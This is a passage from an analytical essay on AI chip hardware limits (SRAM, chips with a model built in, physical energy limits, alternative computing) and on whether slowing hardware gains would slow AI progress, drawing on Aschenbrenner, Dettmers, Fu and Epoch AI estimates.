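Some companies tried to avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor. Groq filled ordinary-sized chips with it, and Cerebras made processors the size of a wafer. The speeds published in Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) imply that Cerebras' system runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 2,000 tokens per second, 5.6 times as fast as an NVIDIA GPU.

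The drawback is capacity. On A14, SRAM will hold 48 megabits per square millimeter, according to ITHome. A die the size of an H100 filled with nothing but SRAM would hold

48 × 814 ÷ 8 = about 4,900 megabytes,

or 4.9 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need more than 300 such dies for its weights alone, with no room on any of them for arithmetic. Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is insufficient and note that both companies later had to add external DRAM. SRAM is also getting denser slowly. A14's is only 1.28 times as dense as N2P's, two years later.

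SRAM chips can still be useful as part of a larger system. Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so each server can use a chip suited to its task. A prefill chip can use cheaper memory than HBM, while a decode chip can use SRAM for its high bandwidth. NVIDIA reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and announced the Groq 3 chip in March 2026, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

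An invented example shows how much money the split might save. Suppose a GPU costs $100, including $40 for HBM, and an operator uses half of its GPUs for prefill. If $10 of cheaper memory replaces the HBM in the prefill chips, each of them costs $70. The average cost per chip falls from $100 to $85, which raises performance per dollar by a factor of 1.18. Better chips for decode could add to this, but the operator can separate the two phases only once.

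### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the wiring that does the multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Its first test chip, the HC1, is made on an older 6-nanometer process and runs only Llama 3.1 8B. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter. CBINEWS reports that AMD wants the chips to work alongside its GPUs.

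Taalas' published speed is nearly 17,000 tokens per second, which it describes as 73 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200 at a tenth of the power. That comparison implies only about 230 tokens per second for the H200, a typical rate for a GPU serving one user with 16-bit weights. The gap narrows when many users share a GPU:

| Chip | Users | Total tokens per second | Watts | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
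| HC1, company figures | | 16,960 | 200 | 85 |
| H100, 16-bit weights | 1 | 203 | 700 | 0.3 |
| H100, 16-bit weights | 122 | 5,111 | 700 | 7 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 weights | 540 | 36,000 | 2,300 | 16 |

The GPU rows are upper limits calculated from memory bandwidth for an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,000 tokens of context per user. The HC1's advantage per joule shrinks to about five times against a fully loaded Rubin, although it still generates each answer far faster. These figures include no independent measurement of the HC1, and real GPUs fall short of their limits.

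Model size is a problem for these chips too. The next one, the HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters. At that density, Kimi K3 would take 140 chips, each with its own design because each would hold different weights. The chips would still need ordinary memory for users' contexts, so long conversations would gain less than short ones.

The other risk is that the model becomes outdated. Operators can adjust the built-in model with a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, but any larger change requires a new chip. Taalas says this is less expensive than it sounds, because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between models and a new design takes about two months to manufacture. That shortens the wait for a new chip but doesn't make the old chips useful again.

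If an operator can use a GPU for five years but a chip with a built-in model for only one, the specialized chip has to produce five times as many tokens per dollar of hardware each year to match the GPU. These chips are therefore most attractive for small models that stay in service for years, such as those for speech recognition or simple classification. Eliminating the weight traffic is a one-time gain, and later versions would depend mostly on denser transistors for further improvement.

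### How far conventional chips are from physical limits

All of these candidates use conventional digital circuits, so the same physics limits them. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or about 27 °C,

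E = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase nearly 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. A real chip can't get close to that limit, because its circuits need extra energy to store bits reliably and to charge their wires.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more realistic limit for a chip doing 4-bit arithmetic. They added the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

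energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The estimate uses wide ranges for both quantities, 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The lower number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which 10% switch at a time. The higher number allows for control circuits and other overhead. At the geometric midpoints of both ranges, switching takes about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation.

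For the wires, they assumed an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometers and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The energy needed to charge a wire scales with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.25 volts would cut that energy by a factor of about eight. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so a chip would need more of them to keep the same speed.

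Ho and colleagues drew many random values from these ranges and estimated a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

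The same estimate gives different amounts of headroom for Rubin, depending on the format:

| Chip, dense arithmetic | Operations per joule | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | about 207× |
| Rubin, 16-bit, at 2,300 watts | 1.7 × 10^12 | about 170× |
| Rubin, 4-bit, at 2,300 watts | 1.5 × 10^13 | about 310× |

The gain is larger in 4-bit arithmetic because Rubin does only 8.75 times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per second, instead of 16 times. At the historical growth rates of 26% to 40% a year, a 170-fold gain would take 15 to 22 years, though engineers may not approach the limit at a steady rate. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects much less shrinkage, with the spacing between transistor gates falling only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037.

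Memory could stop the gains much earlier. The estimate covers wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the longer ones to DRAM. At full speed, Rubin's memory uses about 470 of its 2,300 watts. Even if everything else used no power, a program that keeps the memory busy would become at most 4.9 times as efficient (2,300 ÷ 470), unless memory also improved or the program reused more of the data it fetched.

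Energy isn't yet the main cost of an AI chip. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price.

### Analog, reversible and superconducting computing

Ho and colleagues limited their estimate to digital chips that store information as electric charge and release nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. Other kinds of hardware could in principle exceed it.

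An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device (how easily current flows through it). Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. With voltages of 1 and 2 and conductances of 5 and 7, the wire carries a current of 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, so the chip has done two multiply-accumulates without reading a weight from memory.

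An analog chip has to convert its output current back into a digital number, which takes energy and circuit area. Noise also increases the energy needed for high precision. If random thermal motion is the main source of noise, each additional bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy required. Analog computing therefore works best with few bits, where digital arithmetic also uses the least energy.

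Reversible computing recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. Charging a wire suddenly to voltage V wastes ½CV², where C is its capacitance. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t wastes about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance. If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of that from sudden charging. But the circuit is much slower, so a chip needs more transistors for the same throughput.

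To go below Landauer's limit, the circuit must also avoid erasing information. An ordinary AND gate gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't show which pair went in. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. Ho and colleagues say this kind of design is very hard to implement in digital chips because engineers would have to redesign the circuits so that signals arrive at the right times.

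Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance, but they usually need temperatures of about 4 kelvins. Landauer's limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvins than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvins to room temperature. The minimum total energy is therefore the same as at room temperature, and real refrigerators use several times more than an ideal one. Any advantage has to come from switches and wires that waste very little energy. Such a machine would also need a large, fast memory that works at low temperature or a link to one outside the refrigerator.

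These technologies are still in the laboratory and don't compete with GPUs for large language models. TSMC's announced processes through 2029 don't include them. An early working device would still need years of development before it could affect the supply of AI computing.

### Faster matrix multiplication

In October 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes only about n^2.25 operations instead of n³. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this doesn't change practical computing. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) works out an explicit version of the method, but the overhead of this version is far too large for any matrix in a real model.

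Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices is more practical. It replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, so using it once could raise speed by at most a factor of 1.14, and the extra additions it requires reduce that gain. *FalconGEMM* (2026) uses methods that need fewer operations to try to exceed a chip's nominal peak speed.

### Size, timing and limits of the candidates

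The gains in this table measure different things, so multiplying them together would not give a forecast.

| Candidate | Size of the gain | Timing | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 2.3× energy efficiency from N3P to A12 (TSMC) | Production in 2029 | Repeatable, but density is growing slowly |
| Larger packages | 5× Rubin's processor dies, 2.5× its memory stacks | Production in 2028 | More cost and power at each step, then the size of a wafer |
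| Processing near memory | 2–5× bandwidth per watt (estimate) | Early designs, not yet in leading accelerators | One-time move, then denser connections |
| High-bandwidth flash | About 10× capacity per stack (estimate) | In development | One-time step, then growth in flash density |
| Weights in SRAM | About 5.6× a GPU's speed on a small model (published speeds) | Available now | Very little capacity per chip |
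| Separate prefill and decode chips | 1.18× performance per dollar (invented example) | Starting now | One-time |
| One model built into the chip | About 5× a fully loaded Rubin's tokens per joule (calculated from company figures) | Test chip in 2026 | One-time, and lost when the model becomes outdated |
| Analog, reversible and superconducting computing | Unproven for large language models | No production date | Conversion and noise, slow switching, or cooling |
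| Faster matrix multiplication | At most 1.14× for each use of Strassen's method | Software, available now | Extra additions and data movement |
| All improvements to conventional digital arithmetic | About 170× Rubin's 16-bit energy efficiency (estimate) | 15–22 years at past growth rates | Physical |

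## Whether the end of these gains would slow AI progress

Hardware gains can run out without slowing AI, because developers can also buy more chips, run them for longer or find better training methods. The argument that AI progress will slow for lack of hardware gains therefore needs four premises:

1. Recent hardware gains came mostly from sources with a limit.
2. Those sources are nearly used up.
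3. Nothing of similar size will replace them in time.
4. AI progress depends on hardware improving at its past rate.

### Two versions of the argument

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats better chips as one of three sources of growth that will fade at about the same time. He writes that the field is "in the middle of a huge scaleup reaping one-time gains this decade". He measures progress in "effective compute", which multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, whereas Moore's law at its fastest gave a factor of 10 to 30 in a decade.

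In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner treats spending as the largest of AI's one-time gains. He expects clusters of chips costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, after which budgets could grow little faster than the economy, which grows about 2% a year. Chips improved as AI moved from CPUs to GPUs and from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to FP8, and as designers adapted them to the Transformer. He expects chips to be fully specialized by the end of the decade, with little left to gain beyond Moore's law. Algorithms should also improve more slowly once most of the people with the talent to work on them are doing so, though he is least sure of this part. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, may be a long way off if it doesn't arrive within five to ten years.

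Dettmers expects the slowdown much sooner. He argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources, but that in AI, exponential improvement in GPUs offset this, so developers got steady progress for roughly steady increases in cost. He thinks GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and have since gained only from one-off features. In his view, any further change to number formats would trade off memory use against computing speed. In December 2025 he wrote that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", and he expected improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

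### Whether GPUs peaked in 2018

Lower-precision number formats, matrix units and sparsity account for most of the growth in peak speed between 2012 and 2022, which supports the first premise. The claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018 is stronger, and whether it is true depends on the kind of arithmetic.

Speed per dollar has improved little for ordinary FP32 arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra, which came nine years after the P100 of 2016, is 7.5 times as fast but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys only 1.4 times as much speed.

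Progress in 16-bit matrix arithmetic slowed but didn't stop. Blackwell Ultra is 20 times as fast as the V100, NVIDIA's leading data-center GPU in 2018. If the V100 cost about as much as the P100, speed per dollar rose by a factor of 3.6 in eight years, or about 17% a year.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar across all AI chips grew 49% a year, but most of that growth came from a single change of chip generation. A reasonable pessimistic case is therefore growth of 15% a year, close to the rate for NVIDIA's GPUs at 16-bit precision.

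### Unused speed in existing chips

Dan Fu, who leads GPU software work at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers' essay a week later. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers leave most of their chips' speed unused. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of peak speed, and utilization when running models is often below 10%. He expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from training in FP4.

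Better software could speed up training by at most about a factor of four, because even large matrix multiplications reach only 80 to 85% of a GPU's peak. Actual improvements have been smaller. In *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025) tuned ten training workloads on Blackwell systems and raised utilization by more than 25%, with a median gain of about 35%. At the median gain, a run at 20% utilization would rise to 27%. They work for Lambda, which sells computing time, so they had a reason to choose workloads with room for improvement.

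Low utilization in text generation is harder to fix, because limited memory bandwidth causes much of it. Better code can recover that lost speed only by reducing the amount of data the chip has to read.

Software can still remove delays. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, which combines all the steps of decode into one program that stays running on the GPU. With GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, TileRT generated up to 500 tokens per second per user on a B200 server, about a threefold speedup with no new hardware.

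Utilization is also a one-time source of gains, since it can't exceed 100%. If growth in chip performance per dollar fell from 49% to 15% a year, developers would have to find an extra 30% a year elsewhere to keep the same pace (1.49 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30). Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would make up the difference for 2.7 years, and raising it to 80% would do so for a little over five.

### The delay between chips and models

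Fu also argues that today's models are a poor guide to what today's hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. He cites the clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs that had not yet produced a model at the end of 2025.

Later events support his view. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Grace Blackwell, a system built around a GPU generation from 2024. By then NVIDIA had moved on to Rubin, which is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic and has 2.4 times its memory bandwidth.

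Part of the delay comes from construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Another part comes from having to serve a model after training it. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* notes that the first units of a new chip are too few to serve a large flagship model to all its users, so it makes sense to train on them first and release the model once more of the same hardware is ready.

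If chips stopped improving now, models would probably keep benefiting from past improvements for about two years. After that, the hardware slowdown would affect them fully, so the delay would change only the timing of any slowdown in AI progress.

### Whether new sources will keep appearing

Every major source of AI hardware gains so far has had a limit, but another has always followed. Matrix units came after 16-bit numbers and were followed by 8-bit numbers, sparsity, larger matrix units and the second die. An optimist can argue that another source will follow 4-bit numbers, even if nobody can name it yet.

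One way to gauge the strength of this argument is Laplace's rule of succession. After n successes and no failures, the rule puts the chance of another success at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, six successes imply an 88% chance that a seventh source arrives and a 70% chance that three more arrive in a row. But the count is debatable, because the moves to 16, 8 and 4 bits are arguably one source used three times, and larger matrix units continue an earlier idea. With only two distinct successes, the chance is 75% for the next source and 50% for three in a row. The rule also assumes that each success is a fair sample, but people notice a long run of successes mainly because it hasn't ended.

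Other gains in computing have faded, such as those from faster clocks and better designs for Bitcoin mining chips. AI chip designers have an advantage because new kinds of model give them new work to specialize in, which is a better reason for optimism than the number of past successes.

NVIDIA added tensor cores to the V100 only months before finishing the design, so someone studying its plans a year earlier could have missed the largest design gain of the decade. Another new circuit could arrive just as suddenly if existing factories can make it, but a new manufacturing process takes years to develop. The lack of an obvious successor to these gains is therefore strong evidence that manufacturing will not provide one through about 2031, but weak evidence that chip design won't.

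To keep performance per dollar growing at 49% a year instead of 15%, new sources of improvement would have to contribute a factor of 3.7 every five years. Few candidates offer that much on their own for ordinary workloads, so several would have to succeed.

### Whether AI could speed up the replacements

Dettmers rejects the possibility that AI systems could help engineers find and build new sources of hardware gains, even if those systems were superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. He says superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture, testing or integration of HBM, and that GPUs have no meaningful improvements left for it to find. His reason is again that each step of progress takes exponentially more resources, whoever does the work. He offers this as a general principle and gives no measurements from chip design.

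The evidence against a slowdown comes mostly from software. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarizes a debate between Dettmers and Fu, who said AI agents had become good enough to write GPU kernels, the small programs that control how a chip does its arithmetic. Fu considers this one of the hardest programming tasks and says that agents, like interns, need clear context and well-defined tasks. Better kernels raise utilization on existing chips, and developers can install them within days, but they don't raise the chips' peak speed or bandwidth.

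AI could also shorten research that engineers do on computers. For example, software that proposes and simulates circuits might greatly shorten a search like Dally's for a practical way to use sparsity. But a new method may be impractical, as OpenAI's method for multiplying matrices was.

Manufacturing limits how much time faster design can save. Suppose a new chip takes four years, with two and a half for design and one and a half for making, testing and installing it. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall to

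2.5 ÷ 10 + 1.5 = 1.75 years.

Even instant design would leave the year and a half of physical work. These figures are invented, but physical work would set a minimum time whatever the exact split. It probably takes up a larger share of the time for a new memory technology or manufacturing process, so faster design would help less there.

A faster design cycle also uses up known gains sooner. AI might help designers make the last two halvings of precision in two years instead of six, but the gains from precision would then end four years earlier. To keep growth going, AI would also have to find new sources of gains.

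### How much of compute growth comes from better chips

The premise that AI progress depends on past rates of hardware improvement is easier to test with numbers. The growth in the computation used for the largest training runs is a product of two factors:

growth in training compute = growth in compute per dollar × growth from everything else

"Everything else" is mostly higher spending, but it also includes longer training runs. If training compute grows fourfold a year and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4, the rest must supply

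4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.9.

If yearly growth in compute per dollar then falls from a factor of 1.4 to 1.15 and everything else stays the same, training compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Its doubling time rises from six months to seven.

The newest measurements give a similar result. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that performance per dollar had grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023:

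```
everything else:             5 ÷ 1.49      =  3.4
chips improve 15% a year:    1.15 × 3.4    =  3.9

doubling time at 5.0× a year:   5.2 months
doubling time at 3.9× a year:   6.2 months
```

Epoch AI measured the growth in training costs separately and found a factor of 3.5 a year, close to the 3.4 in this calculation. The main uncertainty is in the fivefold growth, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

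These figures contradict part of Dettmers' account. He says better GPUs used to keep the cost of progress roughly linear, but training costs were already growing exponentially, by a factor of 3.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Losing most of that quarter would raise costs or slow growth, but it wouldn't bring growth close to a stop.

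### Better algorithms

Better algorithms further reduce the share of progress that depends on hardware. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 16-fold. If chips improve by only 15% a year, effective compute grows 12-fold, and a 100,000-fold increase takes 4.6 years instead of 4.2.

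This calculation treats progress in algorithms and chips as independent, but researchers need computing power to test new methods, so slower hardware growth could also slow progress in algorithms. Aschenbrenner lists limited compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck but doesn't expect it to be decisive. He thinks AI systems that do AI research could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one, which would make a hardware slowdown matter much less.

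AI capabilities have already grown faster during a period when chips hardly got cheaper. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index of model capability, and it found that the best score started growing 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chip performance per dollar had grown only 6% a year since the start of 2023.

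Spending was growing quickly at the time, which weakens the comparison. The total speed of the AI chips sold rose about sixfold in 2023. So capability can improve faster without better chips if developers buy enough of the old ones, but this period is not evidence of what happens when price-performance and spending both stall.

Reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer than earlier models, so progress depends more on the cost of decoding and less on the cost of training alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Cheaper memory bandwidth would help meet that demand even if the largest training runs had enough chips.

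### If spending stops growing

Higher spending can offset a hardware slowdown only while the spending lasts, and other sources of growth in training compute also have limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses one year as a soft limit on training time, so a run that now takes three months could become at most four times as long. At current rates, that fourfold increase equals about ten months of growth in training compute.

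A few developers can also increase their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

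Total capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year. Multiplied by the 49% growth in performance per dollar, this gives 2.5 times as much new compute each year, which matches Epoch AI's count of chip sales. The effect of a hardware slowdown depends heavily on which of these situations developers are in:

| Situation | Growth from everything else | Annual growth and doubling time if chips improve 49% a year | The same if chips improve 15% a year |
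|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs keep their recent trend | 3.4× | 5.0×, 5 months | 3.9×, 6 months |
| Developers grow only as fast as the industry | 1.7× | 2.5×, 9 months | 2.0×, 12 months |
| Spending on training stays flat | 1× | 1.49×, 21 months | 1.15×, 60 months |

In the first row, the hardware slowdown adds one month to the doubling time. In the last row, it adds more than three years because better chips are the only source of growth. In that case, raising training compute 100-fold would take 12 years at 49% annual growth and 33 years at 15%.

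The last row is about the cost of a training run. If the world instead spends the same amount on new chips each year, its total compute still grows, because the new chips add to the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that total compute tripled in 2025, which means two-thirds of it was new that year. If annual spending then stayed flat and no chips were retired, total compute would grow 5.7-fold in three years with chips improving 49% a year, or 3.7-fold with chips improving 15% a year. Epoch AI therefore doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly when spending levels off.

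### Money, power and chip supply

Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and used most of the operating profits of the cloud companies building the most. Once developers can no longer take a larger share of the available compute, keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require spending to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year (4 ÷ 1.49) if compute per dollar improved 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world economy. If compute per dollar improved only 15% a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and would reach about $42 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI says spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

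A hardware slowdown would therefore also bring the financial limit closer. Suppose investors will fund at most a tenfold increase in annual spending. If new compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it can grow 25-fold before spending reaches that limit if chips improve 49% a year, but only 13-fold if they improve 15% a year.

The same applies to power. OpenAI's data-center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about threefold a year, while its compute grew about fourfold a year. Better efficiency accounted for the remaining factor of 1.3 a year. Without it, capacity would have had to grow fourfold a year to support the same growth in compute.

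Power is not an immediate limit for the industry as a whole. SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction in the autumn of 2026 and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It was less confident about 2028, mainly because Texas had frozen permits. An operator that can't get more power can replace its old chips, but the gain depends on the number format. If each Rubin draws 2,300 watts, replacing H100s with Rubins at the same total power gives 1.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic and 2.7 times as much FP8 arithmetic. Most of the FP8 gain comes from NVIDIA's shift toward shorter numbers, which it can't repeat many times.

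Shortages can offset much of a hardware gain by raising prices. Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. If new chips offered 49% more performance per dollar but a shortage raised their price by 30%, a customer who switched to them would get only about 15% more compute for the same money. The forecast doubling of HBM prices in 2027 could have a similar effect. Some buyers may already be in the pessimistic case for reasons unrelated to chip design.

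### The premise that decides the dispute

Aschenbrenner and Dettmers agree that the recent gains came from limited sources, and that ordinary transistor progress won't replace them. Fu disagrees about how much is left, but the unused speed he points to would also run out. The forecasts differ on how much AI progress depends on better hardware, which in turn depends on how long spending can keep growing. Aschenbrenner expects money and algorithms to support rapid growth until about the early 2030s, while Dettmers expects costs to make further scaling infeasible by 2026 or 2027.

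Spending kept growing in the first year after Dettmers' forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Aschenbrenner's timing looks more plausible than Dettmers', but the growth he describes may end before 2030. The companies that finance it already spend most of their profits on it, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will no longer be able to grow faster than the industry. A hardware slowdown would have little effect until that growth ends, but a large effect afterward.

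Plans for individual data centers already suggest slower growth. The largest known site has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise more than sixfold in that time. Developers could make up the difference by training across several sites, running for longer or using chips more efficiently. Outsiders may not quickly learn whether they do, because Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' training runs since early 2025.
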